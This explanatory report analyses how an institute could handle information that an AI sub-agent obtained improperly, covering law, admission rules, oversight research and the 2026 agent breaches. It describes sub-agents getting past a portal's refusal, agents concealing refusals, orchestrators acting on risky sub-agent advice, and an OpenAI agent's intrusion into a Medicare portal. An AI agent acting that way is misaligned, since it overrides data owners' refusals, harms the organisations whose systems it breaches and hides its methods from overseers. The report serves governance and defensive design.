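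There are two other reasons to be careful with the score. NeuroTaint normally counted two texts as similar if their similarity was at least 0.60, but Cai and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the higher threshold made NeuroTaint less likely to raise an alarm where any alarm would be false. Wang and colleagues list both NeuroTaint and Fides as not yet peer reviewed.

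NeuroTaint's recall, the share of genuine cases it found, fell from 93.5% when GPT-4.1 mini ran the agent to 54.7% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute part of this drop to stronger models refusing to act on suspicious content, which left less to find. C's figure does not look suspicious, so a strong orchestrator would probably use it, and the lower recall may not apply.

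To use NeuroTaint, the institute would have to adapt it in two ways. It would need to mark C's access to the file as the suspect input, since A and C both fetched pages from the web and a rule covering the tool would treat them alike. It would also need to examine each claim separately, because NeuroTaint normally treats writing a report as a single action, and the institute already knows that c reached the report.

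## What the law says about using information that someone else obtained improperly

Even if the institute knows that claim 2 rests on C's file and that claim 1 would still be supported without it, it may not know whether it can lawfully publish either one. No single rule covers the use of information that someone else obtained improperly. Whether the use is lawful depends on the kind of information, who is complaining and, in some fields of law, what the user knew.

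These rules mostly assume that the person using the information is not the person who obtained it improperly. If the institute runs C itself, a court may treat C's access as the institute's own act, and the rules that protect recipients would then be of little help. So suppose for now that C belongs to a separate data company that the institute hired to find the number of doses. The company returned one line with the figure c.

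### Trade secrets and "reason to know"

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. It must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Leaving aside breaches of confidence, a person misappropriates a trade secret by

- acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody used improper means to get it
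- using improper means to learn it, and then disclosing or using it without consent
- disclosing or using it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from or through a person who had used improper means.

Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. They do not include reverse engineering or deriving the information independently.

"Reason to know" is broader than knowledge. If the data company's line read "doses rose by 14%, national statistics portal", the institute could fairly argue that nothing looked wrong, since the portal regularly publishes figures like that. That argument would be much harder to make if the line came with an acquisition record that listed a refusal and left the permission field empty. Organisations therefore seem to benefit under this test from learning as little as possible about their suppliers, although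 a court could decide that a figure missing from every published table was reason enough to ask where it came from.

The test applies at the time of each use or disclosure. Suppose c was a trade secret, the institute published it in good faith in March, and the statistics office complained in April. The institute would not be liable for the March report, but it could be liable for a second edition in May that repeated claim 2. The statute is less strict when a secret is disclosed by accident or mistake. If the office had left the file open by accident, the institute could avoid liability by showing that it had materially changed its position before it had reason to know, perhaps by printing thousands of copies.

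A court can order the recipient to stop or, in exceptional cases, let the use continue for a royalty. It can also award damages for the owner's loss and any further unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An institute that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence that it acted in good faith.

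EU Directive 2016/943 has a very similar test. Using a trade secret is unlawful if the user knew, or ought under the circumstances to have known, that it came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. Extra links in a delegation chain therefore do not protect the last recipient. The EU's plain-language summary on EUR-Lex lists unauthorised access to electronic files among the unlawful ways to acquire a secret. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes in its overview of the directive that independent discovery is lawful.

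The remedies are also similar. According to a legislative summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU lawmaking, courts can prohibit further use, order the destruction of files containing the secret, and award damages against those who knew or should have known. If someone originally used the secret in good faith, the directive lets a court order them to pay compensation instead, provided that stopping would cause them disproportionate harm and the payment seems reasonably satisfactory.

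It is doubtful that C's file qualifies as a trade secret. A statistics office gives its figures away, so it may struggle to show that this one had economic value because it was secret. The office would have a stronger argument if investors in drug companies would pay to see the figure before its release, or if the file listed sales by individual pharmacies. If the file is not a trade secret, trade secret law, which has the clearest test for recipients, would not apply to C.

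### Evidence in American criminal trials

American criminal courts have the most developed rules on information that comes from wrongdoing. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If the police violate it, the exclusionary rule generally prevents prosecutors from using what the police found to prove the guilt of the person whose rights were violated.

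The Supreme Court explained how far this extends in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Federal narcotics agents broke into the home of a man named Toy without adequate grounds and arrested him. His statements led them to a second man, Yee, who handed over heroin. The Court excluded Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against Toy. But it allowed a statement by Wong Sun, whom the agents had also arrested unlawfully, because he had gone home and come back voluntarily several days later to make it.

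In Wong Sun v. United States, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that evidence is inadmissible simply because the police would not have found it if they had not acted illegally. Judges must decide whether the police got the evidence by exploiting the illegal act or by means distinct enough to remove the taint. The Court also held that the heroin police took from Yee was admissible against Wong Sun, because taking it had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy.

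In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents entered a Boston warehouse without a warrant, saw bales that they suspected contained marijuana, and left without touching them. They then obtained a warrant without mentioning the visit, went back and seized the bales. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible if the warrant was an independent source. The warrant would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek it, or if they had told the judge what they saw and this had affected the decision to issue it. The Court sent the case back for a finding on whether the agents would have sought the warrant without the first entry.

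In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), police in Iowa violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer, and he led them to his victim's body. About 200 volunteers had been searching the area, but the search was called off before they found the body because he agreed to cooperate. The Supreme Court admitted evidence about the body because the searchers would have found it anyway. Prosecutors who rely on such "inevitable discovery" must show that lawful means would more likely than not have produced the evidence.

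These cases offer a way to decide whether the published spending table, a, is independent of C's file if a footnote in the file named it, which the deletion test cannot do. Under *Murray*, the question would be whether the orchestrator had decided to look for the table before it learned of the footnote. A saved plan with a reliable timestamp could show this. Without such a plan, the institute would need an argument like the one in *Nix*, for example that the research already assigned to A would have found the table because it was on a public portal.

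But an American court would probably not exclude C's file from a criminal trial if the data company acted on its own. The Supreme Court treats exclusion mainly as a way to deter police misconduct, and weighs that benefit against the loss of reliable evidence. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), it allowed evidence from officers who had reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid, because exclusion would have deterred very little misconduct. That purpose applies even less to private wrongdoing. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, since no official had taken part in the theft.

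### Publication by someone who took no part

The Supreme Court reached a different result in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) because of its reasoning about deterrence. During a pay dispute in Pennsylvania, an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between a teachers' union negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki, and the union's president. A local opponent of the union found a tape of the call in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited disclosure by anyone who knew or had reason to know that the interception was illegal, a test much like the one for trade secrets.

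The Court assumed that Vopper had reason to know the interception was illegal, but ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected his broadcast because he had taken no part in the interception, he had received the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public issue. The government argued that punishing publication would discourage interception, but the majority answered that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it.

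The decision has limits. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the callers had little legitimate interest in keeping this conversation private, since the union's president had talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The majority also left open whether the same protection would cover disclosing trade secrets or purely private information.

The institute has a reasonable case under *Bartnicki*, because spending on medicine is a public issue and the data company, not the institute, obtained the file. However, the institute hired somebody to find the figure, whereas the tape in *Bartnicki* arrived unrequested. That does not necessarily remove the protection, because in *Democratic National Committee v. Russian Federation* (2019) a federal judge in New York wrote that a publisher may ask a source for stolen documents and publish them, as long as the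 publisher did not participate in the theft. If the institute had told the company to get past the portal's refusal, it could hardly claim to have taken no part.

Outside the United States, the institute would need a different argument. The EU directive has its own exception for freedom of expression and information, but the exception covers only trade-secret claims.

### Personal data inside an AI model

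European data-protection law, the GDPR, places duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Part of it deals with models whose developers processed personal data unlawfully. The Board's secretariat set out three scenarios in slides for a webinar (EDPB (2025)):

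1. The model still contains personal data, and the controller that developed it also deploys it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that the original violation may make the later processing unlawful as well, depending on the purposes of each.
2. The model still contains personal data, but a different controller deploys it. That controller should check how the developer built the model. According to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*, the checks should cover the source of the data and whether an authority or court has already found a violation.
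3. Somebody anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. As A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* puts it, the earlier violation should not affect the deployment if the controller can show that the deployment involves no personal data.

The second scenario covers recipients, and their duties are stricter than under trade-secret law. A company that takes over somebody else's model has to investigate the model's history, even if nothing looks suspicious. The law firm William Fry warns that failing to do so may lead to sanctions. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset and an order to retrain the model among the possible measures. National authorities have discretion over which to use.

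None of the scenarios fits c exactly, because the orchestrator read one figure and did not train a model on it, but the third is a useful comparison. Suppose C's file had one row for each patient, and C returned only the national total. The total would not identify anyone, so the institute could publish claim 2 without processing personal data. Whoever kept C's full transcript would still hold patients' records, and would need either a legal basis for keeping them or to delete them.

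### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further by requiring companies to destroy models as well as data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition in its app, to delete the face data it had extracted without users' express consent and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos and videos.

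WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order in 2022 after collecting children's data through an app without their parents' consent. It had to delete the algorithms it had built on that data and pay $1.5 million. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. This extends the remedy to recipients, though indirectly, because the order binds Rite Aid and not the third parties.

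Deleting the model is meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it should not have had, even if the model also learned from lawful data. If a tenth of the training photos came from people who never agreed, the company may have to delete the whole model, but it can train a new one on the other nine-tenths. For the institute's report, the same approach would remove claim 1 as the orchestrator wrote it, because it drew on c, and let a fresh model write a new version from a and b.

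Most of these orders are settlements, so they give little guidance on what a court would impose on a company that contested the case. They also mostly concern companies that misled their own users or failed to ask their permission, whereas the statistics office is not the institute's customer.

### Buying data from a scraper

Reddit's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity is closer to the institute's situation, because Perplexity says it only received data from others. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy in federal court in Manhattan, alleging that the last three had scraped (automatically copied) Reddit posts from Google's search results. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports that Reddit wants damages and a court order against both the scraping and the use of the data. In its complaint, Reddit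 (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit had increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

Reddit's main claim relies on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to copyrighted works. The measure here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors away from its results pages. Reddit says it published a test post that only Google's search engine could read, and the post later appeared in one of Perplexity's answers.

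In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) argued that it stood at the end of a long chain. Users wrote posts, Reddit published them, Google showed excerpts, the scrapers copied Google's pages, and Perplexity received the results. The company relied on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the federal appeals court for New York wrote that Section 1201 targets circumvention, not the later use of materials. Perplexity also argued that Reddit's amended complaint changed the wording but not the facts when it called Perplexity a user of SerpApi's tools instead of a purchaser of its services.

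On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the case to continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that he found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the parameters and run the queries. He did not hold Perplexity responsible for SerpApi's conduct. Section 1201 has separate provisions for companies that make circumvention tools and those who use them.

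The defendants had also argued that SearchGuard does not control access, since anyone can read the same pages. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door with face recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. SerpApi had argued that Reddit does not own most of its users' posts and that the protective measures belong to Google (Weld, 2026, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*). The judge nevertheless found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect the content.

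The judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law preempts them. He also dismissed a separate DMCA claim against SerpApi because SearchGuard restricts access to content but not what people do with it later. A civil conspiracy claim survived. The ruling concerns Reddit's allegations, which Reddit still has to prove. According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, Perplexity maintained after the ruling that Reddit was trying to control access to public pages it did not own.

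In December 2026, the court also largely refused to dismiss Reddit's scraping claims against Oxylabs. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that neither the company's location in Lithuania nor the fact that it also offers its service for legitimate purposes made a difference.

Google has had less success with its case against SerpApi in California. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* reports that the judge dismissed an amended complaint in November 2026 and gave Google until the end of the month to try again. The judge wanted more facts about matters such as Google's licences and did not rule that scraping is lawful. Engelmayer had already distinguished Reddit's case from an earlier dismissal in Google's, because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement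 with Google.

Two other rulings help define the limits of Reddit's theory. In December 2025, another New York judge held that ignoring a site's robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, is not circumvention (Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). The portal's refusal looks more like SearchGuard than robots.txt, because the portal turned C's request away. In a separate lawsuit over visits to Reddit's own site, a federal judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and returned five claims to state court (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). A website's terms are harder to enforce against a company that bought the data and never visited the site.

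The institute's position under the DMCA would therefore depend on how it got the figure from the data company. If the institute typed its own query into the company's tool, and the tool then got around the portal's refusal, its conduct would resemble what Reddit says Perplexity did. If it bought a figure the company already had, its conduct would be closer to Perplexity's own account. In either case, the statistics office would have a claim only if the portal's barrier protected a copyrighted work. The file as a whole might qualify in some countries, but a bare fact such as "doses rose by 14%" does not.

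### What would happen to C's file

| Body of law | What the recipient must know or do | What may follow | Does an independent source help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret statute | Know, or have reason to know, of the improper means | An order to stop, damages or a royalty | Yes, independent derivation is lawful |
| EU trade-secret directive | Know, or ought to have known, that the secret came from an unlawful user | An order to stop, destruction of files, damages | Yes, independent discovery is lawful |
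| US criminal evidence | Nothing, since the officials' conduct decides | The court excludes the evidence | Yes, if the illegal search did not prompt it |
| *Bartnicki* | Take no part in the wrong, even if the recipient knows of it | Constitutional protection for publishing on a public issue | The publisher does not need one |
| GDPR, Opinion 28/2024 | Check a model's origin before deploying it | Fines, limits, erasure or retraining | Not by itself, though anonymisation can |
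| FTC deletion orders | The orders contain no test for recipients | Deletion of data and of models built on it | Only for a new model |
| DMCA, as applied in the Reddit case | Take part in the circumvention | Damages and an order to stop | Not for the circumvention that already took place |

Claim 3 is safe under nearly all of these rules, because the spending table was public and none of the claim's content came from c. Claim 1 is safe under trade-secret law if the institute relies on a and b, but an order modelled on the FTC's would require the institute to write it again. Claim 2 is the least safe, because if c were a trade secret, the institute would have to stop using the claim once it learned what C had done, unless *Bartnicki* or the exception for free expression protected it. If c were not a trade secret, the institute might be free to keep publishing the claim even though the statistics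 office had a good complaint against the data company.

The exclusionary rule is only a partial analogy for the institute's report, though probably the most tempting one because it has exact terms for derivative evidence and independent sources. The rule protects a defendant against the state, and the institute is not prosecuting anyone. The rule's main justification, deterrence, also applies only in part. Leaving c out of the report would not deter C, which is software, but it might deter the people who configure C if they lose something when the institute rejects their work. The factual question in *Murray*, whether the wrong prompted the later search, is still useful whatever rule the institute then applies to the answer.

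A more practical reason the rules on models are a poor match is that a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model, so regulators may demand that the developer retrain or delete it. The institute can delete claim 2 and its copy of the file in a few minutes. The example also doesn't involve the people those rules protect, unless the file describes individual patients or pharmacies.

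Trade-secret law fits the relationship between the institute and the data company best, but only if the two are separate. If the institute runs C and a court attributes C's access to it, the institute is the party that used improper means, and the US statute has no "reason to know" test for that party's own later use. The institute could not rely on *Bartnicki* either, because it would have taken part in the access, and it could not argue that someone else got around the portal's refusal. The orchestrator's ignorance of what C did would then count for much less than a customer's ignorance of what an outside company did.

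## Rules for what an orchestrator may accept from its sub-agents

An institute that runs its own sub-agents gains little legal protection from not knowing what they did, so it has good reason to check their findings before using them. An *admission rule* determines whether an orchestrator may use what a sub-agent returns. The check should happen before the orchestrator reads the finding, because reading it could influence everything the orchestrator writes afterwards. Software outside the model can hold each finding, check its acquisition record, and release or withhold it.

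### Accept, quarantine or reject

The software could ask four questions about each finding:

1. Is there a record, and did the software around the sub-agent write it?
2. Did the delegation cover what the sub-agent did?
3. Did the owner of the information permit the method?
4. If the sub-agent met a refusal, did the owner lift it before the sub-agent continued?

If the answers are satisfactory, the software accepts the finding and releases it to the orchestrator. If the record shows a breach that the institute has no power to approve, the software rejects the finding. The orchestrator may not use a rejected finding, but nobody deletes it. The software quarantines uncertain findings, and the orchestrator cannot read them until a person has decided what to do with them.

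| Finding | Delegation | Method | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's spending table | Covers published pages | Ordinary download | None | Accept |
| B's price index | Covers price tables | Query with B's own token | None | Accept |
| A market report that C bought without approval | Does not cover purchases | Ordinary purchase | None | Quarantine |
| C's dose figure | Covers published sources only | Opened an unpublished file | One, never lifted | Reject |
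| C's dose figure, with no record | Covers published sources only | Unknown | Unknown | Quarantine |

The market report goes into quarantine because the institute can still approve the purchase, whereas it cannot approve C's access to the unpublished file.

Some answers will be wrong, especially if a language model has to interpret a website's terms or an ambiguous refusal.

### When the record is missing

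The simplest policy is to accept every finding unless something flags it. This keeps research fast, but a missing record would not trigger a flag, so the orchestrator would accept C's figure if C had fetched it with a script that the logging software did not capture.

The opposite policy is to reject every finding unless a record proves the sub-agent obtained it properly. This would exclude C's figure, but it would also exclude A's spending table if the logging software had crashed briefly. The loss hardly matters for a public table, because A can download it again with logging switched on. It matters more for an interview, a live price or a page that has since disappeared.

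A third policy requires more proof when the stakes are higher. Infosecurity Magazine recommends something similar for agents' logs, with less detail for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or change records. The institute might accept an unrecorded finding as background reading but not as the only support for a published claim. However, a finding's importance may not be clear when the orchestrator receives it. The dose figure could start as background and end up supporting claim 2, so the software would have to check it again before publication.

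The institute's choice also depends on who runs the sub-agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The institute can require records from its own agents and write the same requirement into a contract with a data company. It can't require anything from an unknown agent on the open internet, so rejecting every finding that lacks a record could mean not using such agents at all.

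Varying the proof required from sub-agents seems the most workable policy for research, provided that the orchestrator quarantines any finding with a missing record if a published claim would depend on it. The institute should find out how often its records are missing before adopting this policy. Infosecurity Magazine suggests trying to explain one consequential agent action from the past week using only existing records.

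### How many flags are correct

Even when a checker is good, most of its flags can be false if improper findings are rare. Suppose sub-agents return 10,000 items and obtained 1% of them improperly. A checker that catches 95% of the improper items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 95 improper items and 495 proper ones.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
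| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or about 16%. If the software rejected every flagged item, it would discard 495 proper items and 95 improper ones, or about 5.2 proper items for each improper one. That may still be worthwhile if using an improper item does more than about five times as much harm as losing a proper one. A newspaper about to publish patients' records would probably accept that loss, but a student collecting background reading might not.

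Quarantine avoids the automatic loss but takes up people's time. At ten minutes per item, 590 reviews would take 98 hours, and a reviewer who finds that five flags in six are false may start approving flagged items without much thought. A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 90 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also increase the number of missed items from 5 to about 10. Two language models reading the same record would probably share some mistakes, which would make the improvement smaller.

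The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1% rate. The same checker's flags would be correct 68% of the time if sub-agents obtained 10% of the items improperly, and about 2% of the time if they obtained one item in a thousand improperly.

Similar arithmetic shows how much weight to give a missing record. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are improper, logging fails for 2% of the proper items, and half of the improper ones have no record because the sub-agents used scripts. Then 198 proper and 50 improper items lack a record. A missing record therefore raises the chance that an item is improper from 1% to about 20%, which is enough to justify asking questions but not to conclude that the sub-agent did anything wrong.

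### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for models that direct other agents. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its models, and the version available in June 2026 treats a Claude model that directs sub-agents as their operator or user, roles normally held by a business or person using Claude. A sub-agent should therefore follow the orchestrator's reasonable instructions, much as an employee follows a manager's, but not an instruction to act illegally.

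The orchestrator should treat what its sub-agents return as "conversational inputs", the same category as documents and search results. If C's message told the orchestrator to download the rest of the office's files, the orchestrator should treat that instruction as information about the message and would not have to obey it.

Anthropic also asks Claude to judge how reliable such inputs are. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of poor-quality websites. C's figure would probably count as reliable because it comes from an official source. The passage doesn't include a similar test for how a sub-agent obtained its finding. Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems.

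OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, and faithfulness to human intent comes first. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, explains the "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The chain of command also applies when an agent has to fill in details that its instructions leave out.

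Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the new version that are relevant to C's conduct. In the first, a user asks ChatGPT to book a business trip within agreed limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, which the model must not exceed even if doing so would benefit the user. In the second, a user asks it to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and it learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. It must not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. By the same reasoning, C should have reported the portal's refusal and stopped.

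According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI has also made it a user-level principle to control and report side effects, the unintended consequences of an agent's actions, with clearer guidance on authorisation. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this rule used to be at the root level, the highest, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. The change may make little difference in practice, and OpenAI still associates the root level with preventing violations of the law. But it would be a problem if a user's permission were enough to let an agent ignore harm to somebody else.

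The sample code in OpenAI's *Multi agent* is a useful example of how to delegate. It tells an orchestrator to give each software release to a separate sub-agent, which may use only that release's notes, and not to invent missing details. The institute could write a similar instruction for C and add that a refusal is an acceptable result.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. An institute that wants to exclude improperly obtained information therefore needs its own admission rule, even if the developer of the models it uses has published good principles.

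### Do orchestrators question their sub-agents?

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what orchestrators do when one sub-agent gives dangerous advice and another contradicts it. In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator could consult four sub-agents, one with a risky goal and three that worked in the user's interest. In one case, a user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool that would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator let one sub-agent run the tool, and another checked it only after the deletion.

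The researchers could also change the label an orchestrator saw for a sub-agent, such as its model family, without changing the model behind it. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three kinds of surrounding software, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 systems. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often an orchestrator obtained the risky response. Requiring orchestrators to consult all four sub-agents did not solve the problem. A safer response was then available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

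The 72% applies only to cases with a contradiction, which seem to have been uncommon. Mao and colleagues counted 760 runs in which a risky sub-agent kept its influence after a contradiction, fewer than 3% of the total. They also found that orchestrators ignored contradictions most often in the systems that did the least harm. For example, Kimi-K3 acted on the risky response in 92.0% of contradicted cases but had the lowest score for final harm. So the institute couldn't assume that its orchestrator questions sub-agents just because past reports had caused no trouble.

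A language model graded the runs, and its grades agreed reasonably well with experts' on a sample of 96. The study is also about dangerous advice, not improperly obtained information. C's case is probably harder for an orchestrator, because A and B have no information about the portal's refusal and so cannot contradict C.

Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences the researchers tried. Checking before acting helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence to the orchestrator. Both results support a rule that the orchestrator should ignore which model a sub-agent runs on and accept a finding only if its acquisition record is attached. Putting this rule in the orchestrator's prompt would probably not be enough, since a similar instruction about citations helped only slightly in the tests by Hirsch and colleagues.

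### When the problem comes to light after publication

Suppose the admission rule fails, the institute publishes the report in March, and an employee reads C's transcript in April. The institute should first stop relying on the figure, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. The institute also needs to remove c from the orchestrator's saved plan and notes, where later tasks could pick it up, and to put a notice on the published report.

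It can then use the deletion test to find the claims that have lost their support, in this case only claim 2. It can separately check whether c led the orchestrator to the spending table. It should also find out whether anyone has used claim 2 since publication. If another institute has cited it, a correction on the original web page may never reach that institute's readers.

Next, the institute can look for an independent source for the number of doses. It might ask the statistics office to release the figure, or buy dispensing data from the commercial database with the owner's permission. The agent that searches should not receive c, because a request to "confirm that doses rose by 14%" encourages it to look for that number. The institute can instead ask it to "find the number of doses dispensed". The result doesn't have to be exactly 14%, because prices rose by 20% and claim 2 would be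 true for any smaller increase in doses. If the institute finds no lawful source, it has to withdraw the claim.

The employee who commissioned the report should hear about the problem immediately, and the statistics office soon afterwards. The office needs the date, the file's address, a description of what C opened, and a list of who has seen it. It may also need to close the hole that C used. The institute may want legal advice before admitting anything, but it can send a short first notice before investigating fully. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent opened an Australian agency's files on 18 June and that the agency did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

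The hardest decision is whether to delete the file. The office may want the institute to delete every copy, since each one could leak. But the file is evidence of what C took, and deleting it could make the institute look as if it had something to hide. American courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit. European data-protection law lets an organisation keep personal data it needs for legal claims, even when someone asks for it to be erased.

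A reasonable compromise is to delete the file from every system that people or agents use and keep one encrypted copy with a lawyer or another outsider. The institute would keep the log of C's actions and a hash of the file, but nobody working on the report could open the copy. If the office still has the original and agrees that the hash identifies it, the institute may not need to keep a copy. Otherwise, the two sides can set a date to delete it, after any claim has been settled or has expired. If they can't agree, a court may have to decide, and the institute should not delete the last copy in the meantime.

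### What the rules may cost

An admission rule will sometimes exclude accurate information. C's figure may be exactly right, and the institute's readers would learn less without it. Excluding it may do no good in a single case, since the intrusion has already happened. The better argument for exclusion is its effect on the people who configure the agents for later tasks. Quarantine reduces the loss, because a person can still release a proper item or find the same fact elsewhere. Some loss remains, though, and a rule that discarded 495 proper items to exclude 95 improper ones would be a poor rule for most research.

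A badly designed rule can also reward concealment. If C reports the portal's refusal and the software rejects the figure, while silence gets the figure accepted, then silence works better. Developers who train or select agents by how often orchestrators accept their findings could end up with agents that leave refusals out. To avoid this, the rule has to satisfy

P(accept | no record) ≤ P(accept | reported refusal)

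where P is the probability of the outcome. A policy of accepting everything without a flag fails this condition, because it accepts every finding that has no record. Sending unrecorded findings to quarantine helps only if reviewers don't release them more readily than findings with a reported refusal. It is safer still to take the record from the software around C, so that C's silence makes less difference. Developers should also count an honest report of failure as good work, as in OpenAI's airline example. Even then, an agent that expects a check on its method may try to hide the method from the software as well.

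The most serious objection is that the rule could suppress something the public needs to know. If C's file had shown that officials knew a common medicine was killing patients and had said nothing, a rule that made the software discard the file would be indefensible. This is one reason the software should not delete the files it rejects.

There are good reasons for the orchestrator to keep the file in quarantine and alert a person, rather than publish the file or contact the authorities itself. That person can verify the file, consult a lawyer and decide whether the public interest justifies using it. Anthropic discusses a similar situation, in which Claude discovers evidence of a massive financial fraud during a task. The case for intervening seems strong, but Claude may not know about innocent explanations or investigations already under way, often cannot verify the evidence, and may be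 the target of a deception designed to provoke it into intervening.

Such an exception should apply only to using information that an agent already has, not to obtaining it. Otherwise, C could get around any refusal by predicting that the file it was denied would be important. The exception also works badly if the person who decides has something to hide. If the file showed that the institute had helped to conceal the deaths, its managers could leave the file in quarantine indefinitely. An outside reviewer with access to quarantined items would make that harder, but the institute would have to appoint the reviewer before anything went wrong.

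## What investigators could reconstruct from the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Investigators then had to work out which agents had acted, how they got in, what they took and what happened to it. The institute would have to do the same for C. In some cases investigators could read the agents' transcripts, and in others they had only the traces agents had left on public websites.

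### The Medicare statistics portal

The real case closest to C's involved an internal OpenAI agent that was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

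| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
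| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

Many reports correctly date the access to 18 June in universal time (UTC). The usual figure of 84 days before OpenAI gave notice mixes two time zones, because it counts from that date to 10 September in Australia. The actual gap was just under 83 days. One day makes little difference here, but an investigator who made the same mistake when matching two organisations' logs could search the wrong day's entries.

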